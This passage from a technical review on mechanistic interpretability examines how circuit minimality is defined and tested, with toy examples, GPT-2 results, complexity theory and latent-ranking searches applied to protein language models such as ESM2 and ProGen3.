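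The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ fails if any one node is removed, but $v_1$ passes on its own, so testing single removals would never reveal that $v_2$ and $v_3$ can be removed together. Hadad and colleagues give the first five nodes as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but removing any one of the five changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal by their own definition. The whole network is a better example because $v_6$ is always 0, so removing it has no effect.

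### The grades in the three-latent example

The grades also apply to the earlier example, $y = 0.6\max(a, b) + 0.4c$. Let a circuit's score be the value of $y$ when its latents stay at 1 and the others go to 0. The smallest circuits then depend on the threshold:

| Score required | Smallest circuits |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 | {a}, {b} and {c} |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | {a} and {b} |
| Above 0.6, up to 1.0 | {a, c} and {b, c} |

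At a threshold of 0.7, both {a, c} and {b, c} are cardinally minimal. The full set {a, b, c} is only quasi-minimal, because removing c lowers the score to 0.6 but removing either a or b alone does not lower it.

At a threshold of 0.5, latent c is no longer in any minimal circuit, even though it is the only latent whose removal from the intact system lowers the output. The full set is no longer even quasi-minimal, because it still passes when any one latent is removed.

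The metric matters as much as the threshold. Suppose that a set qualifies if removing it from the intact system lowers performance by at least 0.5. The smallest such set is {a, b}, because performance drops by only 0.4 if either latent remains. With the same threshold, the smallest set that can produce the behaviour has only one member.

### When single removals are enough

A criterion is monotone if adding units to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. The three-latent score is monotone because switching a latent on never lowers $y$. The XOR criterion is not monotone, because $\{v_1\}$ passes and $\{v_1, v_2\}$ fails.

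With a monotone criterion, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. If a locally minimal circuit $C$ contained a smaller circuit $C'$ that passes, then removing any unit of $C$ that is not in $C'$ would leave a circuit that still contains $C'$, and so passes by monotonicity. This would contradict the local minimality of $C$.

Monotonicity doesn't rule out smaller circuits elsewhere in the network. If a behaviour occurs when p is active or when q and r are both active, then {q, r} is subset-minimal even though {p} is smaller.

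Real scores are often not monotone. Adding a head that suppresses the right answer can push a circuit back below the threshold, and if the criterion is closeness to the original output, adding a unit that promotes the answer can overshoot. Hadad and colleagues prove that removing units one at a time can then stop too early. In their counterexample, three hidden units contribute to the output

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) + x,$$

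where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For $x$ between 0 and 1 the sum is $x$. Removing any one unit gives a wrong answer, so the search keeps all three, although the last one is enough.

They also describe a type of criterion that is guaranteed to be monotone. The circuit must match the model throughout a continuous region of inputs, not just at sampled points, even when the ablated units are set to any values they take on inputs from a region at least as large. Adding a unit to the circuit restores its true value, which was already one of the values allowed while it was ablated, so the larger circuit also meets the criterion.

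The proof also assumes that any values that units take on separate inputs can all occur together on one input. This is a strong assumption, because the values of units in a trained network usually constrain one another.

### Wang and colleagues' test

Wang and colleagues had defined minimality differently in their study of GPT-2 small. They wanted a circuit without irrelevant heads, so they required each head to matter under at least one condition. For every head $v$ in the circuit $C$, there must be a set $K$ of other heads in $C$ for which

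$$\big|\,F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\,\big|$$

is large, where $F$ is the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name. The researcher first removes $K$ and then measures how much the score changes when $v$ goes too.

In the three-latent example, the full set passes this test because a and b each matter once the other is removed. It is only quasi-minimal at a threshold of 0.7. A circuit that is minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense can therefore contain a smaller circuit that does the task equally well.

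They accepted this deliberately. Their example is a model with two identical chains of components, either of which can produce the behaviour alone. The union of the two chains counts as minimal because every component matters once the other chain is removed.

All 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit passed, though some only narrowly. Removing one of the heads that steer the model away from the repeated name lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24 when the three similar heads had already been removed. For two of the backup heads, the logit difference fell only from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop equal to about 1% of the full model's 3.56.

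The test is lenient because one favourable $K$ is enough. The researchers usually removed the rest of the head's group, but for some heads they had to choose $K$ more carefully. They also had no benchmark for how large a change an irrelevant head might cause. Since the formula takes the absolute value, a head that harms performance passes as easily as one that helps. With one suppressing head already removed, removing the other raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07, and the researchers counted this increase as evidence that the second head belonged in the circuit.

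### Backup parts

Minimality and completeness conflict when a model has components that take over when others are removed, such as the backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues included eight of these in their circuit, the ones with the largest direct effect on the output after the main heads were removed. Four of them behave much like the main heads, while the others have different attention patterns. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups arise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains it to work without them.

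A circuit without the backup heads can be just as faithful. Wang and colleagues tested a circuit of 13 heads that left out the backup and suppressing heads, among others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. The larger circuit is therefore far from minimal if judged only by size and faithfulness.

They preferred the larger circuit because the smaller one, which has no backups, more clearly failed their completeness test. The larger circuit did not fully pass either. A greedy search found sets of heads whose removal left the larger circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart, and it found similarly large gaps for the smaller circuit.

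The logic gates of Chen and colleagues explain the conflict. A minimal faithful circuit includes only one of an OR gate's senders, but removing the circuit from the model does little damage unless the circuit includes all of them. For an AND gate, a faithful circuit must include every sender, but removing any one of them from the model does the full damage.

Korznikov and colleagues observed the effect when they searched their sparse language model for circuits on 16 story prompts. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits recovered at least 95% of the target word's probability. Removing those neurons from the model cut the probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For "mirror" and "read", among other words, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but removing it left much of the probability intact. They attribute this to redundant pathways.

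The conflict disappears if the criterion includes completeness. In the three-latent example, suppose that a circuit must score at least 0.7 alone and that removing it must leave a score of at most 0.3. Only {a, b, c} passes, so the smallest circuit now includes both a and b. Whether to use such a criterion depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know about the backups, but these add little to an account of what the model does on an ordinary input. Niels and Iván likewise think that one can argue for or against requiring backups.

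For a monotone criterion, the sets whose removal breaks the behaviour also determine the smallest circuit. At a threshold of 0.7, removing either {c} or {a, b} makes the three-latent system fail. Any circuit that passes must contain at least one member of each of these sets, so it needs c and either a or b. Hadad and colleagues prove the general result that the smallest circuit is the smallest set that shares a unit with every breaking set.

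### How the unit affects minimality

Dividing the same computation into different units can change whether a circuit is minimal. For example, Niels and Iván's network has a node A and two constants, +1 and −1, that cancel out. Removing only one constant ruins the output, so the circuit of all three nodes is locally minimal and passes Wang and colleagues' test.

If we treat the two constants as one node, O, its output is always 0. Removing O changes nothing, so the circuit {A, O} is not minimal. Splitting O back into its two parts makes the circuit minimal again. One would expect the opposite, since smaller units should give a researcher more ways to remove something unnecessary.

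Finer units can also make a minimal circuit non-minimal. Suppose the two constants remain separate, but a new node adds them and passes the sum to the output. This node is always 0, so removing it has no effect. The full circuit is therefore no longer minimal, although the network computes the same thing as before.

Subset minimality avoids the stranger of these two results when ablating a large unit is the same as ablating all its parts. In that case, if A alone passes when the constants form one unit, it also passes when they are separate, so no larger circuit that contains A can be subset-minimal. However, to check subset minimality, the researcher has to test the removal of groups of units.

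Cardinal minimality still depends on the unit being counted. Suppose head P can do a task alone, and heads Q and R can do it together. The smallest circuit counted in heads is {P}. But if P contributes ten latents and Q and R contribute one each, the smallest circuit counted in latents consists of the two latents from Q and R.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supplied the benchmark that Wang and colleagues' test lacked. Their units are the edges between attention heads, MLPs, inputs and outputs. To test whether an edge is necessary, they proceed as follows:

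1. Remove the edge from the circuit and record the average absolute change in the task score.
2. Add a random path from input to output to the original circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the change. Repeat this 1,000 times, or 10,000 times for the circuits in GPT-2 small.
3. Compare the results. The starting hypothesis is that the circuit's edge has a larger effect than 90% of the random ones. If the data reject it, the edge is unnecessary.

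The method assumes that random paths are irrelevant to the task and uses them to estimate how much change an unnecessary edge causes. A circuit fails the test if even one of its edges is unnecessary. Testing hundreds of edges would produce false alarms, so the method corrects for the number tested.

Two further tests cover the circuit's performance. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. The independence test requires the performance of the model without the circuit to be statistically unrelated to that of the full model, as it should be if the circuit is solely responsible for the model's performance.

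| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (two-layer model) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation (four-layer model) | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Name task (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Naming a year later than a given one (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

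It is unclear whether the documentation circuit is minimal. The paper's main results count it as minimal, but according to an appendix, it fails the minimality test and fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from random ones.

A circuit failing a minimality test because of one edge in hundreds would not mean much, so Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues also removed edges cumulatively, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the edges in the year circuit and about 20% in the name circuit without reducing faithfulness. As they removed more edges, the name circuit's faithfulness both rose and fell, as one would expect from a circuit with suppressing heads. This is also direct evidence that scores in a real model need not be monotone.

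The name circuit thus passes one minimality test and fails another. Both results can hold because every head can matter under some condition even if many of the edges between the heads do not. Despite their surplus edges, both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, which is evidence that they are not arbitrary.

### How hard it is to find a minimal circuit

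*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network. It considers multi-layer perceptrons with single neurons as units, and mostly requires the circuit to reproduce the model's output exactly. Its results concern the worst case, meaning the hardest network an algorithm might be given.

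| Task | For one known input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| The same, but the circuit must also be subset-minimal | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find at most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |

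A problem is usually considered feasible if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. If a problem is NP-complete, a proposed solution is easy to check, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find one in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The hardest problems in the class $\Sigma_2^p$ are probably harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit is difficult if it must work for all inputs, because one has to rule out failure on every input.

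Trying every circuit of $k$ neurons in a network of $n$ takes on the order of $n^k$ tests, which is infeasible for all but the smallest $k$. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general, even if the network is shallow and the circuit is small. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so a researcher cannot tell in advance whether they are common enough for a simple search to find one.

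The feasible task is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, a notion Adolfi and colleagues introduced for this purpose. Such a circuit passes but has at least one unit whose removal makes it fail. The full network passes and the empty one fails, so if units are removed one by one in any order, some removal must turn a pass into a fail. Binary search finds such a point quickly. But the resulting circuit can be nearly useless as a small explanation. In the XOR network, with the nodes in numerical order, removing the first three makes the network fail, and so does removing only the first. The search then stops and returns all six nodes, with $v_1$ marked as essential.

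Hadad and colleagues compare how many times each procedure has to test a circuit. For 10,000 units, halving takes about 14 tests. Going through the units once and removing each one that isn't needed takes 10,000 tests, and the result is subset-minimal if the criterion is monotone. Repeating the passes until no more units can be removed guarantees local minimality for any criterion, but can take up to about 50 million tests. None of these procedures guarantees the smallest circuit.

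Backup parts pose a related problem. Adolfi and colleagues ask whether a model's output would stay the same no matter which group of up to $k$ neurons is removed from a given set. Answering this is intractable in general but feasible if the set is small. GPT-2 small has 11 main and backup name-movers, and a set of that size has only 2,048 groups to test.

#### What this means for heuristics

Practical search methods run in polynomial time, so they cannot solve the hard problems in every case. For example, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time, whenever doing so barely changes the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this algorithm is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this explains why its results can look convincing and still contain many unnecessary parts.

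The theorems do not show that such a method fails on any particular model. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks could have structure that makes small circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far points the other way. Part of that evidence is the work of Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, which is weak support because researchers found most of the circuits in it by hand. The surplus edges may be due more to the researchers' methods than to the difficulty of the problem.

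The proofs also do not cover latents. But a transcoder is itself a perceptron with one hidden layer, so there is little reason to expect circuits of latents to be easier to find in the worst case.

Because the single-input problems are NP-complete, a researcher can efficiently translate them into logical satisfiability problems, which existing solvers often handle well even when they are large. No such efficient translation is likely to exist for sufficient circuits that must work on all inputs.

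A heuristic search usually doesn't come with a proof that its circuit is minimal. Checking that the circuit meets the criterion is easy, but ruling out a smaller one is as hard as the original search. The task becomes manageable if the researcher considers only subsets of the circuit already found, and if that circuit is small. Senthil Kumar points out that a circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, few enough to test them all. A circuit of 400 edges has $2^{400}$, which is too many to test, but if the criterion is monotone, testing the 400 single-edge removals is enough to establish that the circuit is subset-minimal.

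## Searching by ranking latents and adding the best

Because researchers cannot try every possible set of latents, most searches score the latents separately and build a circuit from the ones that score highest. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose the inputs and the metric $m$, and measure the original model's score, $m_{\text{clean}}$.
2. Score every latent by its estimated effect on the metric, and combine the scores from all the inputs.
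3. Rank the latents by score.
4. Start with an empty circuit and add the highest-ranked latents in small batches.
5. After each batch, rebuild the model's output from the circuit and measure the metric again.
6. Stop when the circuit reaches a target, such as 70% of $m_{\text{clean}}$.

Papers often call this a greedy search, but it scores the latents only once, at the start, whereas a textbook greedy search would rescore the remaining latents after every addition. Scoring once takes little compute. A search that adds 32 latents at a time and has a limit of 1,000 rebuilds the output at most 32 times. Marks and colleagues use a simpler version that keeps every latent whose effect exceeds a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold is equivalent to taking more latents from the ranked list.

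### Scoring latents with gradients

The obvious score for a latent is its indirect effect, but measuring this takes a separate run of the model for every latent on every input. Researchers usually estimate it from the gradient $\partial m/\partial a$, the rate at which the metric $m$ changes with latent $a$. One ordinary run of the model (a forward pass) followed by one backward pass gives the gradient for every latent.

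Attribution patching assumes that the metric keeps changing at this rate all the way to the latent's value on the contrast input:

$$\text{IE}(a) \approx \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \big(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\big).$$

This takes one forward pass on each of the two inputs and one backward pass, however many latents there are.

Without a contrast input, the researcher can ablate the latent to zero instead. Setting $a_{\text{patch}} = 0$ turns the estimate into $-a \cdot \partial m/\partial a$, and its absolute value is the score known as activation times gradient:

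$$\Delta(a) = \left| a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} \right|.$$

Computing the ranking takes one forward and one backward pass. Because the ranking ignores the sign of each latent's effect, a latent that makes the right answer less likely can rank as high as one that makes it more likely, and adding that harmful latent may lower the circuit's score.

Both estimates assume the metric changes linearly with the latent, so they are wrong when the relationship is curved. Two invented metrics illustrate this, both with a latent that is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the contrast input.

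| Metric | True effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(a,\, 0.9)$ | −0.9 | 0 | −1.0 |
| $\max(0,\, a - 1.5)$ | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.4 |

The metric $\min(a, 0.9)$ is flat at $a = 2$, so its gradient there is zero and attribution patching misses the effect. The metric $\max(0, a - 1.5)$ rises at $a = 2$ but is flat below 1.5, so attribution patching overstates the effect by a factor of four.

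The last column uses a more careful estimate. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at $N$ points between the two values:

$$\text{IE}(a) \approx \big(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\big)\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{patch}} + \frac{k}{N}(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{patch}})}.$$

If only one latent moves, this estimate approaches the true effect as $N$ grows, because the total change along a path is the average slope times the distance. But moving each latent alone would be as slow as patching. All the latents at the same depth can instead move together, and the estimate divides their joint effect among them. Latents at different depths need separate passes, since changing an early latent also changes the later ones. The extra computation therefore grows with the number of points times the depth of the network.

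In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most latents and error nodes, but it underestimated the true effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients with ten points was much more accurate there, and the model is small enough that the extra computation was practical.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied the method to Gemma-1 2B, a language model with about 30 times as many parameters, and found that the estimates were still worse in early layers. Partly for this reason, they searched only layers 10 to 17 of 18. They were also looking for latents that represent a task, and early layers mostly process individual tokens. A circuit found this way cannot show where the information entering layer 10 came from.

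### The search on the three-latent example

Even exact scores can lead to a circuit that is larger than necessary. In the earlier example, $y = 0.6\max(a, b) + 0.4c$, all three latents equal 1 in the clean run and 0 when ablated. The table shows what the search returns if it adds one latent at a time and breaks ties alphabetically. The gradient estimate assumes that the software splits the gradient of the maximum equally between $a$ and $b$ when they are tied.

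| Score used for ranking | a | b | c | Circuit at threshold 0.5 | Circuit at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed from the full system | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | {c, a} | {c, a} |
| Gain when added to the empty circuit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | {a} | {a, b, c} |
| Activation times gradient | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | {c, a} | {c, a} |

Ranking by removal puts c first because c has no substitute. Alone, c scores 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the search adds a and reaches 1.0. It then stops with two latents, although {a} alone scores 0.6, because it never checks whether it can remove c.

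Ranking by addition makes the opposite mistake at a threshold of 0.7. Latents a and b rank highest, both scoring 0.6, but b adds nothing once a is in the circuit. The search reaches the threshold only after adding c, so it returns all three latents even though {a, c} would be enough.

Rescoring after each addition would fix this. Once a is in the circuit, adding b would gain 0 and adding c would gain 0.4, so the search would choose c. But rescoring does not help with an AND gate, because none of its senders on its own improves an empty circuit.

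A less accurate score for single units can even give a better circuit. Suppose that b is 0.99 instead of 1. The gradient of the maximum with respect to b is now 0, so b scores 0 and a scores 0.6. Removing a has a true effect of only 0.006, so its score is 100 times too large. Yet the search happens to return the smallest possible circuits, {a} at a threshold of 0.5 and {a, c} at 0.7. Mueller and colleagues observed something similar on Qwen, where ranking edges by a gradient estimate worked far better than patching each edge separately.

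The same problem appears with real latents. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (2025), a forum post, reports a search in a language model with nine billion parameters. In one task, the model reads Python code that looks up a name in a dictionary, and the model has to predict either the stored number or an error message. Circuits built by ranking latents with integrated gradients never recovered more than half of the model's performance. Circuits of the same size did better when a method selected the latents jointly, so the ranking was the limitation, not the available latents. The two methods' results were much closer on subject-verb agreement.

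### Contact prediction in ESM2

Nainani, Reimer and colleagues used the ranking method to study how ESM2 predicts which parts of a protein touch (*Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, 2025). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, so segments far apart on the chain can end up side by side. An add-on to ESM2 estimates the probability of contact for every pair of amino acids.

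Earlier work had found that ESM2's predictions can change abruptly when most of the chain is hidden. The model may fail to predict that two segments touch, then predict it well once a few more amino acids are visible. The two inputs are nearly identical but produce very different outputs, which makes them ideal for patching. Nainani and colleagues found such a jump in the 650-million-parameter version of ESM2 for two proteins, the bacterial enzyme MetXA and the yeast enzyme TOP2.

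Their metric is the sum of the predicted contact probabilities between the two segments, divided by the same sum for the fully visible protein. Revealing two more amino acids raised it from 0.02 to 0.58 for MetXA, and revealing four raised it from 0.06 to 0.86 for TOP2. The input with more visible amino acids is the clean one, and the other is the corrupted one.

Nainani and colleagues took their variables from SAEs that other researchers had trained on the residual stream at every fourth layer, eight layers in all, with 4,096 latents per layer. They counted a latent separately at each position in the protein, so about 400 positions gave roughly 13 million latent-token pairs, far too many to patch one by one. They therefore scored the pairs by integrated gradients with ten points, kept the top $K$, set the rest to their corrupted values, and looked for the smallest $K$ that preserved 70%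 of the clean score.

MetXA needed 2,401 pairs, or 0.022% of the total, and TOP2 needed 1,801, or 0.015%. The corrupted scores are so low that recovery is still about 68% for both proteins after subtracting them as a baseline.

The percentages make the circuits look sparser than they are. Each SAE allows only 64 of its 4,096 latents to be active at any position, so more than 98% of the pairs are zero in any one run. Most of those are zero in both runs and could not affect the result. Each circuit's size is roughly 1% of the number of pairs that can be active in a single run. The sizes are probably also approximate, since both end in 01, which suggests that the researchers increased $K$ in steps of at least 100.

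#### One layer at a time

The 2,401 pairs were too many to interpret by hand, so Nainani and colleagues also searched each layer separately. They restricted one layer to its top-ranked pairs and let every other layer run normally. The smallest set that still reaches the target is that layer's bottleneck.

| Protein | Layer | Score with error nodes alone | Target | Pairs in the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
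| MetXA | 4 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 30 |
| MetXA | 8 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 11 |
| MetXA | 12 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 50 |
| TOP2 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 29 |
| TOP2 | 8 | 0.59 | 0.60 | Not analysed |
| TOP2 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 18 |
| TOP2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 25 |

These sets are much smaller than the full circuits because only one layer at a time loses information. Kharlapenko and colleagues saw a similar difference in Gemma-1 2B on tasks where the model has to work out a rule from examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. They needed about 500 nodes across eight layers for an average faithfulness of 0.6, but only 10 to 60 when they restricted the ablation to layers 11 and 12. Adding up single-layer results would therefore underestimate the size of a circuit that has to work in all layers at once.

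The third column of the table gives the score for the error nodes without any latents. In layer 8 of TOP2, this score is 0.59, and the target is 0.60. Nainani and colleagues treated the target as met and left this layer out. If they had run the search, a few latents would probably have been enough, and the circuit would have looked extremely compact even though nearly all of the behaviour in that layer passes through a part of the activation that the SAE failed to explain.

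The Gemma 9B post describes the perverse incentive this creates. A worse SAE leaves more information in its error nodes, so its circuit needs fewer latents to reach the same faithfulness score, which makes the SAE look better. Nainani and colleagues deal with this by measuring each latent's contribution against the gap between the error-only score and the target. In layer 8 of MetXA, for example, the latents have to account for only 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14.

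#### What the latents do

In layer 4, many latents respond to short patterns in the chain. One activates two positions before the amino acid isoleucine, and in MetXA it activates only when the isoleucine at position 133 becomes visible. In later layers, some latents respond to whole domains, the large structural units that many proteins share. Nainani and colleagues tested 23 domain latents on thousands of other proteins, and 18 separated proteins with the domain from those without it almost perfectly.

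To test whether the pattern latents activate the domain latents, they measured how much of a pattern latent's effect on the score passes through a given domain latent (the path-specific effect). In MetXA, the latent for the enzyme's own type of domain depends on several pattern latents. The evidence supports a process in which ESM2 detects short patterns, uses them to identify the kind of protein, and then predicts the contacts.

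Much of the circuit remains unexplained. The latents that the researchers could label made up a third of the pairs in MetXA's layer 4 and accounted for 35% of the gap to the target. In layer 12 they made up only 16% of the pairs and accounted for 38% of the gap. Latents for domains that MetXA does not have mattered more than those for its own domain. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model compares the protein with related folds. The labels may instead be too narrow, and these latents may respond to structural features that several kinds of protein share.

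Scoring latents separately can understate their combined effect, as one of the measurements shows. In layer 12 of TOP2, ablating the latents for the protein's own domain lowered the score by 0.125, and ablating those for other domains lowered it by 0.008. Ablating both groups together lowered it by 0.158, about a fifth more than the sum of the two separate drops. The two groups seem to be partly redundant, like a and b in the three-latent example.

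### Protein families and mutations

Tsui and colleagues applied the same kind of search to a much smaller version of ESM2, with eight million parameters and six layers. Their cross-layer transcoder has 3,200 latents per layer, or 19,200 in total. They count each latent once for the whole protein, so their circuit sizes can't be compared with the pair counts for MetXA and TOP2.

For each protein family with at least 50 known members, they collected the members and four times as many proteins from outside the family. They trained the probe on 90% of these proteins and set aside up to 128 of the rest for the search. They scored each latent by activation times gradient, with the probe's output as the metric, and added up the scores over the family members in the search set. They then added latents in batches of 32 until the circuit reached the target or contained 1,000 latents. The target was

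$$\theta = \min\big(0.7\, m_{\text{clean}},\; m_{\text{all}}\big),$$

where $m_{\text{all}}$ is the score with every latent switched on. They included $m_{\text{all}}$ because a transcoder with large reconstruction errors may not reach 70% of the original score even with all its latents.

Predicting the effects of mutations worked in much the same way. The data came from 12 sets of laboratory experiments, each of which had measured how well many mutated versions of one protein function. The probe was a small convolutional network, and the metric was rank correlation. These are the average results:

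| | Protein family (F1) | Mutation effects (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ESM2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, all latents | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, circuit | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Per-layer transcoders, all latents | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Per-layer transcoders, circuit | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The cross-layer circuits contained 150 latents on average for protein families (0.8% of the total) and 167 for mutation effects (0.9%). Sizes varied widely, with standard deviations of 204 and 221.

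For protein families, about half of the drop from 0.92 to 0.73 happens before the search begins. Replacing the MLPs with the full transcoder accounts for 0.10 of the drop, and discarding more than 99% of the transcoder's latents accounts for the other 0.09. For mutation effects, the transcoder accounts for a drop of 0.09 and the search for only 0.03. Better transcoders would therefore help at least as much as a better search.

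Some of the latents have plausible biological roles. In one protein kinase, a layer-1 latent responds to the amino acid arginine and feeds a layer-3 latent for the three-amino-acid motif mentioned earlier, which contains arginine. Two layer-5 latents respond to regions that bind or anchor ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate group a kinase transfers. These latents are among the most active, but the most active latents don't necessarily affect the classifier most.

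They also used the mutation circuits to design proteins. They picked 4, 8 or 16 latents from a circuit, favouring those with high scores, and set them to unusual values. They then used the altered model's predictions to choose amino acids, allowing at most five mutations. A separately trained network predicted that the resulting proteins would function better than ones with random mutations, but they did not make the proteins in a laboratory. The comparison shows that some high-ranking latents influence the relevant predictions. It does not test whether the search correctly separated the latents that belong in the circuit from those that don't, which would require steering with latents from outside the circuit as well.

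#### Is 79% recovery good?

Tsui and colleagues report that their family circuits recover 79% of ESM2's performance, which is 0.73 divided by 0.92. This ratio does not subtract a baseline, and the baseline for F1 can be high.

As an illustration, consider a classifier that calls every protein a family member. With one member for every four other proteins, a fifth of its positive answers are right, and it finds every true member. Its F1 is therefore

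$$\frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{0.2 + 1} \approx 0.33.$$

Measured from that floor, the circuits recover

$$\frac{0.73 - 0.33}{0.92 - 0.33} \approx 68\%,$$

and the full transcoder recovers 83% instead of 89%. Whether 0.33 is the right floor depends on the probe. An empty circuit gives the probe the same input for every protein, so it must give the same answer every time. If that answer is always yes, F1 is 0.33. If it is always no, F1 is 0, and 79% needs no correction. The paper doesn't report the score of the empty circuit, so the true figure for a given family could be either.

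The 74% recovery that Tsui and colleagues report for mutation effects does not have this problem. A probe that gives every protein the same output cannot rank them, so the natural baseline is a correlation of zero.

#### Circuits that outperform ESM2

Some circuits did better than the original model, ESM2. Among families where ESM2's F1 was below 0.5, ESM2 averaged 0.39, the full transcoder 0.40 and the circuits 0.43. In mutation tasks where ESM2's correlation was below 0.2, 37% of the circuits beat it, although ESM2 still did better on average. Tsui and colleagues think the sparse latents filter out noise irrelevant to the task.

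This may be true, but selecting the cases where ESM2 did badly would produce some of the same pattern by itself. A model can score poorly on a family partly by chance, because of which proteins are in the test set, and a slightly different model may score better on the same proteins. The test sets are also small. Even a family with 50 members leaves only about 25 proteins outside the training data, five of them members, to divide between the search and the final test, and the analysis includes smaller families. Choosing the difficult families on one set of proteins and comparing the scores on another would separate the two explanations.

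The target is also very easy to reach for these families. For an original F1 of 0.39, the 70% target is 0.27, which is lower than the 0.33 from calling every protein a member. The empty circuit might meet the target, depending on the probe's default answer.

### How the settings affect "minimal"

The search that Tsui and colleagues ran returns the shortest part of one particular ranking of latents that reaches the target, rounded up to a multiple of 32. This is not the same as finding the smallest set of latents that reaches the target.

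Batch size matters most for the smallest circuits, since a family that needs only one latent still gets 32. The average results suggest that the search often overshoots, because the circuits averaged an F1 of 0.73, while 70% of the original F1 is 0.64 for a typical family. Adding one latent at a time would guarantee a quasi-minimal circuit, because the circuit would fail without the last latent added. With batches of 32, the search guarantees only that the circuit fails without the whole last batch, and there may be no single latent in that batch that is necessary.

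The cap stops a search at 1,000 latents even if the circuit has not reached the target. A circuit that misses the target is not sufficient even by the study's own standard, so including it in an average of "minimal" circuits mixes successes with failures.

Linking the target to $m_{\text{all}}$ sets a lower target for poor transcoders. The per-layer transcoders had an average F1 of 0.50 with all their latents, well below 0.64, so for a typical family the search only had to match 0.50. The resulting circuits count as having reached the target, even though they recovered about 53% of ESM2's score. The rule can also make a circuit larger, because the search has to match the transcoder's full score instead of stopping below it.

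Circuit size also depends on how the researchers rebuild the output. The direct scheme needed the fewest latents, the sequential scheme more, and full replacement the most, as expected, since a circuit under full replacement must also supply the inputs to the attention heads. In all three schemes, most of the latents came from the last layers. Tsui and colleagues attribute this to the many latents there that are specific to single amino acids, while fewer latents are enough to represent the larger structures in the middle layers.

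### A search based on KL divergence

A probe is less suitable for a model that generates proteins, because the behaviour of interest is the model's own output. In *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models*, Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues (2026) therefore adapted the search to ProGen3, which generates proteins one amino acid at a time. Their version has 112 million parameters and ten layers. Each layer has several small networks instead of a single MLP, and uses only some of them for each token. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 46,080 latents to reproduce the combined output of these networks.

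They gave the model the first 80% of a natural protein and let it generate the rest. The score of a latent was

$$\Delta(a) = \left| a \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{KL}}{\partial a} \right|,$$

where KL is the divergence between the original predictions and the rebuilt ones, averaged over the generated amino acids. They again added latents in batches of 32, up to 1,000, and stopped when the circuit's divergence was at most 1.2 times that of the full transcoder.

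The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the rebuilt logit of token $w$ is $p_C(w) - p_M(w)$, the rebuilt probability minus the original one. If the transcoder were perfect, the two probabilities would be equal, every gradient would be zero, and this score would be zero for every latent. The ranking therefore works only because the transcoder makes errors. Latents rank higher if they would change those errors, and these are not necessarily the latents that the original prediction depends on most.

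The stopping rule also depends on the quality of the transcoder. If the full transcoder has a divergence of 0.1, the circuit's divergence must be at most 0.12, but if the transcoder has a divergence of 0.5, the limit rises to 0.6. A circuit can therefore meet the target and still be far from the original model.

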